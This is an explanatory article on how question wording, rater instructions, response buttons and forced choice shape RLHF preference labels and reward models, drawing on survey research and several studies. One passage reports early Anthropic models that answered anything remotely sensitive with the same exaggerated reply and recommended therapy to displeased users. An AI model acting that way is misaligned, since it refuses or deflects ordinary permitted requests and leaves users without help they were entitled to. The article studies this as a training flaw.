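# How instructions, button labels and skip options shape human preference data

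## How a rater's choice becomes training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards outputs that people judge to be good. Chatbot developers adopted it because a language model only continues text after its first round of training, and nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful reply. But most people can say which of two replies is better, and they find this much easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect many of these judgments and train models on them. They also use such judgments to rank finished models.

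A rater is a person who gives these verdicts, for pay or as a volunteer. A comparison is one prompt with two answers for the rater to judge, and a preference label is the recorded result. AI models now supply some of the labels too; the balance between human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online *RLHF Book*. Human raters all enter their labels on a screen with a few buttons, usually with a question above them, and often have written instructions to follow. Different wording or buttons could have given the developer different data.

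### One comparison, from prompt to label

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The developer's software gets two answers from the model. (Lambert reports that labels work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one.) Answer A is three curt lines: blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, use a wool detergent. Answer B is long and friendly, explains why wine stains, and recommends hot water, which shrinks wool. A rater reads both answers and the question above the buttons, then clicks A.

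The meaning of that click depends on the question the rater was asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two tasks used to collect data for an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. In both, crowdworkers saw two possible answers at each stage of a conversation. On the helpfulness task, they were told to choose the more helpful and honest answer. On the red-teaming task, where they tried to draw bad behaviour out of the model, they were told to choose the more harmful one. A click on B therefore marks B as the better answer on one task and the worse answer on the other, so the developer has to keep track of which task each click came from.

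The question is one of six parts of the screen that a designer can change.

| Part | What the designer decides |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether raters pick the "better", the "more helpful" or the "more harmful" answer |
| Instructions | How raters should weigh, say, accuracy against tone |
| Response options | Whether the buttons are A and B alone (a forced choice) or include a third option such as "tie" or "both are bad" |
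| Strength scale | Whether raters also mark how much better the answer is, and on how many points |
| Skip | Whether raters may move on without giving a judgment |
| Layout | Which answer stands on the left, how many items share a screen, what the rater must click to see |

Real rating screens differ on most of these points. Lambert reproduces one from Anthropic's early research that had room for notes and an overall rating of the conversation. Lambert also reproduces a ChatGPT screen that offered two answers very close in content. An early version of the public ranking site Chatbot Arena (now Arena) had a "tie" button. A research demo from the Allen Institute for AI showed a single answer with only a thumbs up and a thumbs down.

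The next step discards some of what the rater expressed. The early Anthropic scale had eight points, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with no midpoint. For training, the developers kept only which answer won, so a strong preference for A and a slight one produced the same label.

### How a label moves the scores

With the labels in hand, the developer trains a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and clicks is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater chooses one of the answers. If the scores of A and B are a and b, then

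P(rater chooses A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Training needs a penalty for bad predictions, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss. Write p for the probability above, and let y be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. Then

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

For a clear choice one of the two terms is zero, and the loss is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. (A tie has no value of y here; extensions of the formula give ties a probability of their own.)

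Suppose the reward model initially scores long, friendly answers fairly highly, and gives A 1.0 and B 1.4. Its probability for A is then 0.40. The rater chooses A, so the loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.91. The slope of the loss is −0.60 in a and +0.60 in b, so training raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, A rises to 1.30 and B falls to 1.10. The probability for A is now 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. If the rater had chosen B, A would have fallen to 0.80, B would have risen to 1.60, and the probability for A would be 0.31.

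Real reward models compute scores with a large network instead of storing a separate number for each answer. A training step changes the network's weights, so the scores of other curt answers and other long, friendly answers shift as well. A quirk in how raters read one question therefore affects scores beyond the comparisons in which it occurred.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.0 and 11.4 would have given exactly the same probabilities as 1.0 and 1.4. The label records only that one answer was judged better than the other, and nobody can tell from it whether either answer was good enough. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative shown, and that in some comparisons every answer is wrong.

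In the last stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. Raters no longer take part. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what the single score combines by this point: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and similar qualities, but also the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged the rater towards. The fine-tuning then optimises strongly for this combined score.

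### How a person arrives at a click

The mathematics starts from the rater's click. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling raters who disagree recovers a true signal. Much of the research on pluralism in AI has challenged the assumption about pooling. The first two assumptions, about the individual rater, are more familiar to survey researchers, who have studied for decades how people get from reading a question to ticking a box.

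Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, set out the standard account of how people answer questions for an AI audience. A person answering well takes four steps. They understand the question and the options (comprehension), search memory for relevant information (retrieval), combine it into a judgment (integration), and match the judgment to one of the options (mapping). Wording can affect the answer at every step, as the wine stain example shows.

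Comprehension depends on what the rater takes "helpful" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues give three possible meanings: informative, emotionally supportive and actionable. A rater who reads it as "informative" may well favour B, which explains why wine stains, while one who reads it as "actionable" will probably favour A. Written instructions are supposed to settle which meaning applies, but survey respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they believe they already understand the concept, and few people think they need a definition of "helpful".

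At retrieval, the rater needs to remember that hot water shrinks wool. A rater asked to pick the more accurate answer will look for facts like this, but one asked which answer they prefer may never think of it and will then judge B on how polite it is. Examples in the instructions also affect what raters recall. When a survey question lists only common examples, respondents tend to leave out less common items, and Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that raters sometimes rely too heavily on the examples in their guidelines.

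During integration, the rater weighs a response's qualities against each other. An instruction to put truth before friendliness sets those weights in advance. Without one, the rater has to decide how far a friendly tone makes up for an error that ruins a jumper. The previous item can also sway the decision, because a response looks better after a very bad one.

The remaining step is mapping, in which the rater fits a judgment to the available options. A rater who thinks both answers are poor but A is less bad will click A if there are only two buttons, but may click "both are bad" if that option is offered. Raters can also go back a step, because reading the options can change how they understand the question. A rater who had only been asking which answer was better may see "both are bad" and start to wonder whether either is good enough.

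These claims about jumpers are predictions from survey theory. Plenty of evidence shows that question wording can change survey answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) cite the classic example of people answering differently when asked whether government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. They add that opinion questions are more open to such effects than factual ones, which suggests that "which answer is better?" is vulnerable. There is less evidence about labelling itself. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether labels improve when developers apply the survey rules for plain, unambiguous wording to rating instructions.

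The four steps also take effort, and people try to limit it. Satisficing means giving a passable answer with less effort than the question requires, for example by choosing the first acceptable option without reading the rest. Survey respondents satisfice more as a survey gets longer, and rating work is mostly the same task repeated.

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no opinion on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that on several political issues, people's answers correlated only weakly with their answers to the same question at another time. A satisficer, by contrast, might have reached a real opinion with more work.

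When raters with no opinion have to choose an answer, their clicks can shrink the score gap a reward model learns, or reverse it if the raters share a habit. Suppose 100 raters judge the wine answers. Sixty have an opinion, and 48 of them favour A. On those sixty clicks alone, the score gap that minimises the loss is ln(48/12), or 1.39 in A's favour. If the other forty split evenly, A gets 68 of the 100 clicks and the best-fitting gap shrinks to 0.75. If all forty choose B because it is longer and looks more thorough, B leads by 52 to 48 and the gap changes sign.

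Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets of human judgments, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that raters' inconsistency systematically leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters also changes the makeup of the group, so the flips show how much the labels depended on those raters, but not which verdict was right. Harm is also a value-laden subject, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences behind many ordinary comparisons, particularly where one answer is clearly better.

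### RLHF as survey research

If raters answer questions much as survey respondents do, one can hold RLHF to the standards of a survey. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) do this in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, which describes RLHF as a hybrid of survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, and content moderation, because it determines which outputs a model may produce. They focus on how developers select and instruct raters, and they find the resulting preferences "neither free-form nor pluralistic" because developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour is, then filter out disagreement or collapse it into a single label.

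They argue that RLHF, judged as a survey, falls short on construct validity (whether the question measures what it is supposed to measure), population definition (whose views the raters represent), aggregation and interpretation. They also argue that, judged as content moderation, its rules are so deeply embedded in the system that outsiders can hardly examine them. Their evidence is a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents since 2017. This covers only one company, whose internal practice could be better than the documents suggest, though they also complain that it discloses too little. Booth had already made the point more sharply in *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), a conference reflection from CNTR, a research centre at Brown University. She wrote that companies often screen for people with agreeable preferences, instruct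 them in what their preferences should mean, and then fit a model whose built-in assumptions may distort the result again.

How damaging this is depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have their own authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what a model should do. A company that wants raters to extend its own judgment has good reason to tell them what "good" means, and doesn't need to recruit a cross-section of the population. But if a company claims to be learning what the public wants, giving raters the same instructions is close to telling voters how to vote.

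Some survey standards do not apply to preference data. A pollster wants to estimate what share of a population holds a view, while a developer wants to predict labels for answers nobody has rated yet. Eckman and colleagues conclude that representing the population faithfully matters less for any single comparison than for the whole dataset. Accuracy matters equally in polling and preference data. Whichever of Coyne's roles the raters have, their clicks have to match their judgments, and whether they do depends on the design of the screen.

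There is little direct evidence on how much interface design affects RLHF data. Lambert calls such design "more of an art than a science", because researchers have not thoroughly studied how subtle changes affect the way people interact with a model. In the closest experiment, Kern and colleagues randomly assigned raters to different layouts of a task that involved marking hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that the share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 27% to 34% across five designs, and that the accuracy of models trained on the labels varied by two to three percentage points. Those raters labelled single posts, so the figures do not show how large the effect is when people compare two chatbot answers.

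Outsiders can learn little about this process from developers' own data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and that developers normally keep private the instructions they agree on with their data vendors.

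## The question on the screen and the written instructions

Rewording the question above the buttons is about the easiest change a developer can make to a rating screen. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) measured how rewording the question affects the labels and the rewards a program learns from them. Their raters compared routes of a van in a simple computer game, so the results carry over to chatbots only in part. But the groups of raters differed only in the question they saw, which is unusual in research on RLHF.

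### One reworded question

In the game, a delivery van crosses a grid one square at a time. It earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the journey. It also loses one point for each move on plain road and two for each move on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. The researchers taught raters these values, let them practise driving, and then asked them to judge 50 pairs of short paths. Most paths were three moves long, and both paths in a pair began on the same square. Because the researchers had set the values themselves, they could check which way of judging paths best matched the raters' choices.

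The researchers were mainly interested in two ways of judging a path, partial return and regret. Partial return is the score the van collects along the path. Regret is how much score the van loses compared with taking the best route from the start. Suppose the van starts on plain road, six moves from its destination. On path A it detours to collect two coins and ends up seven moves away. On path B it drives straight ahead, collects nothing and ends up three moves away.

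| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of three moves | −3 | −3 |
| Coins | +2 | 0 |
| **Partial return** | **−1** | **−3** |
| Best score still to come | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Best possible final score | 42 | 44 |
| **Regret** (best from the start is 44) | **2** | **0** |

Path A has the higher partial return, but path B has the lower regret. Either measure can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. With partial return, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88, that a rater chooses A. With regret, where lower is better, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^2), or 0.12.

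The developer has to assume one or the other before training starts, and most RLHF work assumes partial return. Suppose a rater clicks B because it is the more sensible route. A program that assumes partial return gave that click a probability of 0.12, so its loss is 2.13, compared with 0.13 for a program that assumes regret. Training will then adjust the first program's rewards to make the click more probable, perhaps by lowering the value of coins, even though the rater doesn't dislike coins.

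Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to close this gap by getting raters to judge in the way the program assumes. A control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups saw wordings meant to favour one way of judging. They ran the experiment on an ordinary map and on one with tunnels, where a van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, so a good decision can end badly. Regret leaves out that bad luck. A third measure, the change in expected return, includes it by adding the points collected to the change in the van's prospects.

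| Map | Question | Measure it was meant to favour | Effect on the labels | Learned rewards, against the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small shift as intended, significant (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Ordinary | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Slight shift as intended, not significant | Better |
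| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Slight shift as intended, not significant | Mixed |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Change in expected return | Slight shift as intended, not significant; significant shift towards regret | Better |

The last row shows that a question can affect raters in a way its writers didn't intend. The researchers wanted raters to think about where the van ended up, but the only significant effect was that raters paid more attention to the quality of its decisions. Perhaps "to start with" made them imagine choosing a route, though nobody tested that explanation. The researchers voted on the wordings and had also considered "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?" Other phrasings might work better.

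The "decision-making" question may have had little effect because raters already tended to judge by regret without it. In a related experiment, control raters who saw only "Which path do you prefer?" judged more by regret than by partial return.

To measure the effect on learning, the researchers divided each group's labels into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward function from each set. They then worked out how a van would drive if it pursued those rewards, and counted how often its driving was at least 90% of the way from random to perfect. On the ordinary map, both reworded questions led to driving this good more often than the control question did. The researchers drew these conclusions from the shape of the curves, without a significance test.

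These results come from small groups, with nine raters each on the ordinary map and ten on the tunnel map. The significance tests compared labels pair by pair, so they counted up to 450 labels in a group of nine, even though one person's labels tend to resemble each other. A few raters who happened to like coins could have produced the shift towards partial return. If no wording had any effect and the four planned comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would still be about 19%. Groups this small can also easily miss a real effect, so the non-significant rows are not evidence that wording is harmless.

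The researchers recruited 60 people for the ordinary map and discarded the data from 33 of them because they did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended at a sheep. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well. A developer with a looser filter would have more raters who are unsure what they are judging. The wording might affect those raters' answers more, or less if they barely read it.

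Unlike this task, comparisons of chatbot answers usually treat each reply as one complete decision with no later moves to consider, so the distinction between partial return and regret disappears. It could matter again when raters judge an AI agent's work over many steps, where a sensible plan can fail through bad luck and a careless one can succeed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful there. For single replies, their experiment supports the more modest point that people who know exactly what everything is worth can still answer "which do you prefer?" and "which has better immediate outcomes?" differently.

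### Wording in surveys, speech tests and text ratings

Survey researchers have much larger samples. Their usual method is the split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign people to different wordings of the same question. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported an early test of "forbid" against "allow". In one group, 62% said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but in the other only 46% said that it should forbid them. Forbidding something is logically the same as not allowing it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Bregje Holleman, who later studied the two verbs in detail, argued that people hold much the same opinion under both wordings but differ in how they translate it into "yes" or "no". If so, the difference arises at the mapping step, after people have made up their minds.

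"More helpful" and "less unhelpful" might make a similar pair. A rater who thinks both wine-stain answers are bad could find it odd to call either one "more helpful", and might choose between them for some other reason. This is a guess by analogy with Rugg's question, which was about a political principle. A rater has two concrete texts to compare, so the wording should matter less.

Tests of synthetic speech are closer to the rating of AI outputs. Listeners hear a recording and score it, usually from 1 to 5. Ambika Kirkland and colleagues reported in 2023 that most papers they surveyed did not state what instructions listeners had received. When they kept the recordings the same but varied the instructions about what to rate, the scores of some systems changed. In a 2020 opinion paper on generated text, which included no new experiment, Stephanie Schoch, Diyi Yang and Yangfeng Ji warned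 that one-sided wording could bias human ratings and that researchers seldom published their questions.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 computer science students to judge the "quality" of chatbot answers, and deliberately left "quality" undefined. The students scored each answer by itself from 1 to 5, and at another time chose between the same answers in pairs, with the option of no preference. The 720 pairs came from Anthropic's early data.

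Students agreed with each other about equally often in both formats, in 54% of cases when researchers inferred preferences from scores and 59% when students chose directly. But the preference inferred from a student's scores matched that student's direct choice in only 60% of cases, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with anything. The pairs that caused serious disagreement also mostly differed between formats, with an overlap of about a quarter. A developer who looked only at agreement between raters would have concluded that the two formats were interchangeable.

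Some of that mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency, because people also change their minds when the question stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first found it much better, and in 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not have students repeat a format, so their results don't show how much of the mismatch came from the format.

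### What raters take "helpful" to mean

Raters can read "helpful" as informative, supportive or actionable, and can disagree about whether it includes safety. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open the padlock on a neighbour's shed. One answer gives clear steps, and the other declines and suggests asking the neighbour. Some raters will call the first answer more helpful because it does what the user asked. Others will choose the second because they don't think an assistant should help with a burglary.

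The guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, required raters to judge helpfulness without regard to safety or morality and to score safety separately. Helpfulness ran from 0 to 3, and a plain refusal would normally get 0. Under these rules, the padlock instructions clearly win on helpfulness, so a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels alone would learn to favour those instructions. The labels are easy to interpret as long as everyone who uses them later remembers how helpfulness was defined.

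Anthropic's early work also separated helpfulness from harmlessness, but by giving each its own task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, at one stage, some models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The developers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

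They also traced part of the problem to how they had collected the data. On the harmfulness task, raters steered each conversation towards the worse answer, so beyond the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. A blunt refusal was enough to avoid harm. The developers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Asking for the more harmful answer may find faults efficiently, but a developer who asks only for that will have few examples of how to handle a difficult conversation well.

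### Detailed and minimal instructions

Two projects from 2022 handled this very differently. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions for raters on what made an answer helpful, truthful and harmless, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An obliging but wrong answer could therefore win a comparison in the training data and lose the same comparison in the evaluation, even if the rater's opinion of it had not changed.

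Anthropic gave its raters very little instruction. Its developers said they would mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", because they wanted to test their training methods, not define "helpful" and "harmless". They banned a few people who did very poor work, but did not select raters for agreement. They hoped a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set checked more carefully.

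More recent guidelines cover specific kinds of task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia. On programming questions, raters had to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style. On questions in languages other than English, they had to penalise answers in the wrong language. They could search the web but could not use AI tools. They had to justify each verdict in 10 to 50 words, and could mark both answers as invalid.

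These rules draw raters' attention to qualities they might otherwise overlook. An experienced programmer may prefer short code with no comments and still vote for the commented version because the guidelines reward comments. A model trained on those votes will write more comments. Nvidia may well want this, but the votes don't show that programmers want more comments.

After filtering, the raters in HelpSteer3-Preference agreed very strongly, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The guidelines explain only part of this agreement. Each comparison had three to five raters, and the developers kept the three closest verdicts, then dropped the comparison if even those differed too much. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to recruitment,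 quality control and this filtering.

Raters may learn from more than the written guidelines. The vendor Scale AI supplied raters for the general, science and programming questions, and another vendor, Translated, supplied them for questions in other languages. Given the same response options, Scale AI's raters tended to choose "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. They also suggest that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. The data don't show which explanation is right, because the vendors worked on different questions.

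### Asking for raters' own views

Some studies instead tell raters to use their own judgment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers asked raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", and noted that "preference" data often comes from raters who are applying somebody else's rubric. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* studied whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Its instructions asked for an overall preference and did not present personalisation as desirable, because that would have told raters which answers to prefer.

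Researchers who label text for computers call the two approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive guidelines invite raters' own views, while prescriptive guidelines give raters a standard to apply. The clearest measurement of the difference comes from a 2022 study of hate speech, in which Paul Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. They asked the descriptive group whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. They gave the prescriptive group detailed guidelines and asked whether the tweet met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question without guidelines.

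Agreement (kappa) was close to 0.8 in the group with guidelines and 0.2 or lower in the other two. The guidelines greatly improved agreement, but merely making the question sound objective did not improve it. People asked to apply "the criteria" without being told what they are presumably use their own.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly found that teaching people a measure affected their labels much more than rewording the question alone. In another of their experiments, they taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret. Both groups practised on pairs with feedback, and were then asked to choose the path with the highest value on the measure they had learned. The labels moved strongly towards the taught measure in both groups (p < 0.01), though each group again had only ten people.

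After the lessons, the researchers asked people how often they had agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, so the second group had consistently applied a rule they agreed with only about half the time. Their consistency did not help the program, which learned worse rewards from their labels than from those of untrained raters. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of partial return, which cannot always determine the rewards from this kind of data.

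An instruction can make raters agree more often while moving their choices away from their own views. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the curt answer about the wine-stained jumper, to B, the long answer with the bad advice about hot water, two raters picked at random will agree 52% of the time. The best-fitting score gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41 in A's favour. If an instruction to put completeness first then leads 90 raters to choose B, agreement rises to 82% and the gap becomes ln(90/10), or 2.20 in B's favour. The data looks much cleaner, but the model learns to give advice that ruins jumpers.

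But the instruction could instead have been to check the facts first. Ninety raters might then have found that hot water shrinks wool and chosen A, and agreement would have risen by the same amount. Good instructions give raters knowledge and prompt care that they would not have brought to the task themselves. We can't tell this case from the previous one by agreement alone, because it measures only how uniformly people apply a standard.

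Comparisons between projects are even harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. One would expect detailed instructions to produce a difference in this direction. However, the two projects used different prompts and models and measured agreement between different groups of people, and OpenAI had screened its applicants partly for agreement with its own staff.

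### Whose judgment the question asks for

Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles that raters can fill and explains what each implies for the question on the screen and for how developers should treat disagreement. Whether it matters that raters repeat the developer's view depends on which role they fill.

| Role of the rater | A question that suits it | What disagreement between raters means |
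|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | "Which best fits company policy?" | Somebody has misread the policy |
| Give evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Somebody is probably wrong |
| Give evidence about public opinion | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Opinion may really be divided, and the split is part of the finding |
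| Exercise authority for the public | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | People want different things, and the developer needs a fair way to decide |

InstructGPT's researchers had the first role in mind. In a passage Coyne quotes, they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Given that aim, it made sense to test applicants for agreement with staff, and a rater who follows the guidelines over their own taste is doing the job well.

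Problems arise when a developer mixes roles. Coyne argues that raters cannot speak for the public if the developer chooses them for agreement with its staff, trains them on model answers and overrules them when they deviate. If the developer then announces that "people preferred" its model, it implies that the raters are responsible, even though it made most of the decisions itself.

Vague instructions can also mix roles unintentionally. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of these words. If raters choose differently, the labels combine answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement in RLHF data is often low. The idea is plausible, but Coyne's evidence is a reading of published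 papers. A split-ballot experiment using the questions in the table would be an easy way to test it.

Coyne recommends breaking the judgment up and choosing a suitable role for each part. Google DeepMind partly did this in 2022 with a chatbot whose raters checked answers against specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Two people can agree more easily on whether an answer contains financial advice than on whether it is harmful. The developer still has to decide how much each rule counts, but makes that decision openly instead of leaving it to each rater.

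No set of rules will cover every case, though. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl and colleagues borrow the legal idea of discretion, the freedom a judge has when the law is unclear or two laws conflict. Raters have a similar freedom when principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict or don't settle which response is better. Buyl and colleagues found that raters have a lot of this freedom and use it in different ways. Ranking the principles reduces it but doesn't remove it. If accuracy ranks above friendliness, a rater must still decide whether a friendly answer with a tiny error is worse than an insulting answer with none.

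Both approaches are reasonable for different purposes. A developer that wants consistent behaviour in matters it has thought through should write the standard down, because raters will otherwise invent their own. If the developer wants to know what people like, it should tell raters as little as possible about what to like, and expect them to disagree. The worst choice is to give raters a written standard and then describe the results as a measure of what people like.

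### When people know they are training an AI

Instructions usually also tell raters what their answers are for. In a series of experiments, people behaved differently when they knew that an AI would learn from them.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down splits they find unfair.

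In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and these participants saw a webcam picture in every round as a reminder. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group, who were told nothing about training. The groups did not differ on higher offers, and it made no difference whether an offer came from a person or an AI.

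Participants may have rejected unfair offers only because they hoped for better ones in the later session. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 335 people and told one group that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. However, rejecting an unfair offer cost participants at most 15 cents, because their bonus was 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

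The effect also lasted. Treiman, Ho and Kool's five-experiment study, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), found that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting more unfair offers in a second session, even though the researchers told them these answers would not train anything. The researchers describe this as a habit. If raters form similar habits, removing a line from the instructions may not immediately restore their earlier behaviour.

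The researchers did not ask about motives, so it is unclear whether people do this because they want AI to be fair. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, Kool says the participants may have been "taking the easy way out" and acting on a natural dislike of unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) offers some support for this. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, in some cases including their own. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them more right away and taught the AI to accept such offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

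A newer study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), found the effect only in people who paid attention. Some participants could choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read an explanation of how. Most agreed to the training and skipped the explanation, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers, and making it longer had no further effect. Since the readers chose to read, they may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the text may not explain the whole difference.

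These experiments raise an awkward question about what raters report, although nobody in them compared two chatbot answers, and refusing money in protest is different from choosing the better text. A person might enjoy a flattering answer and also believe that a chatbot should not flatter people. Asking "Which answer would you rather receive?" encourages raters to report the enjoyment, while asking "Which answer should the assistant give?" encourages them to report the belief. A note in the instructions that the labels will train a model used by millions of people might also encourage them to report the belief.

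Both answers are valid, but they suit different purposes. A developer that wants raters to help decide how AI should behave needs their beliefs about that, but those beliefs make it harder to predict what users will enjoy. Paid raters generally know that they are training an AI, while an ordinary user who clicks on one of two replies in a chat window may never have read how the company uses that click. A developer that pools labels from both groups may be combining answers to two different questions, even if the words on the two screens are identical.

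## What changes when raters must choose one of two answers

A rater can understand the question, follow the instructions and still favour neither answer. If undecided raters with only two buttons pick at random, their choices only narrow the gap between the two answers' scores. In that case, a third option would spare raters some annoyance but change little about what the model learns.

Experiments on moral choices and on shopping suggest that undecided people often choose systematically rather than at random. These experiments did not involve chatbot answers, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong with preference data than of how often it does.

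### Kidneys and coin flips

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people recruited online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each of 15 questions described the patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. Participants read that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. One group of 62 people could choose either patient or "flip a coin". Another group of 60 saw the same pairs but had to choose one of the patients.

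For each question, the researchers counted votes for the more popular patient (the majority patient) and the less popular one (the minority patient).

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

One could try to predict the forced-choice result from the first row alone in two ways. Dropping the coin votes gives the minority patient 74 of 655 votes, or 11.3%. Splitting them equally gives 211.5 of 930, or 22.7%. Under forced choice, the minority patient actually received 149 of 900 votes, or 16.6%, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both counting rules (p < 0.01). Their test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treated the votes as independent, although each person cast 15.

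To bring the minority share in the first group up to 16.6%, about 80 of the 275 coin votes, or 29%, would have to go to the minority patient. That share would be 50% if the undecided voters picked at random and 11% if they split the way decided voters did. A mixture would fit, with a little under half of the undecided votes cast at random and the rest following the decided voters' split. This calculation assumes that the two groups were alike and that only people with no preference chose the coin.

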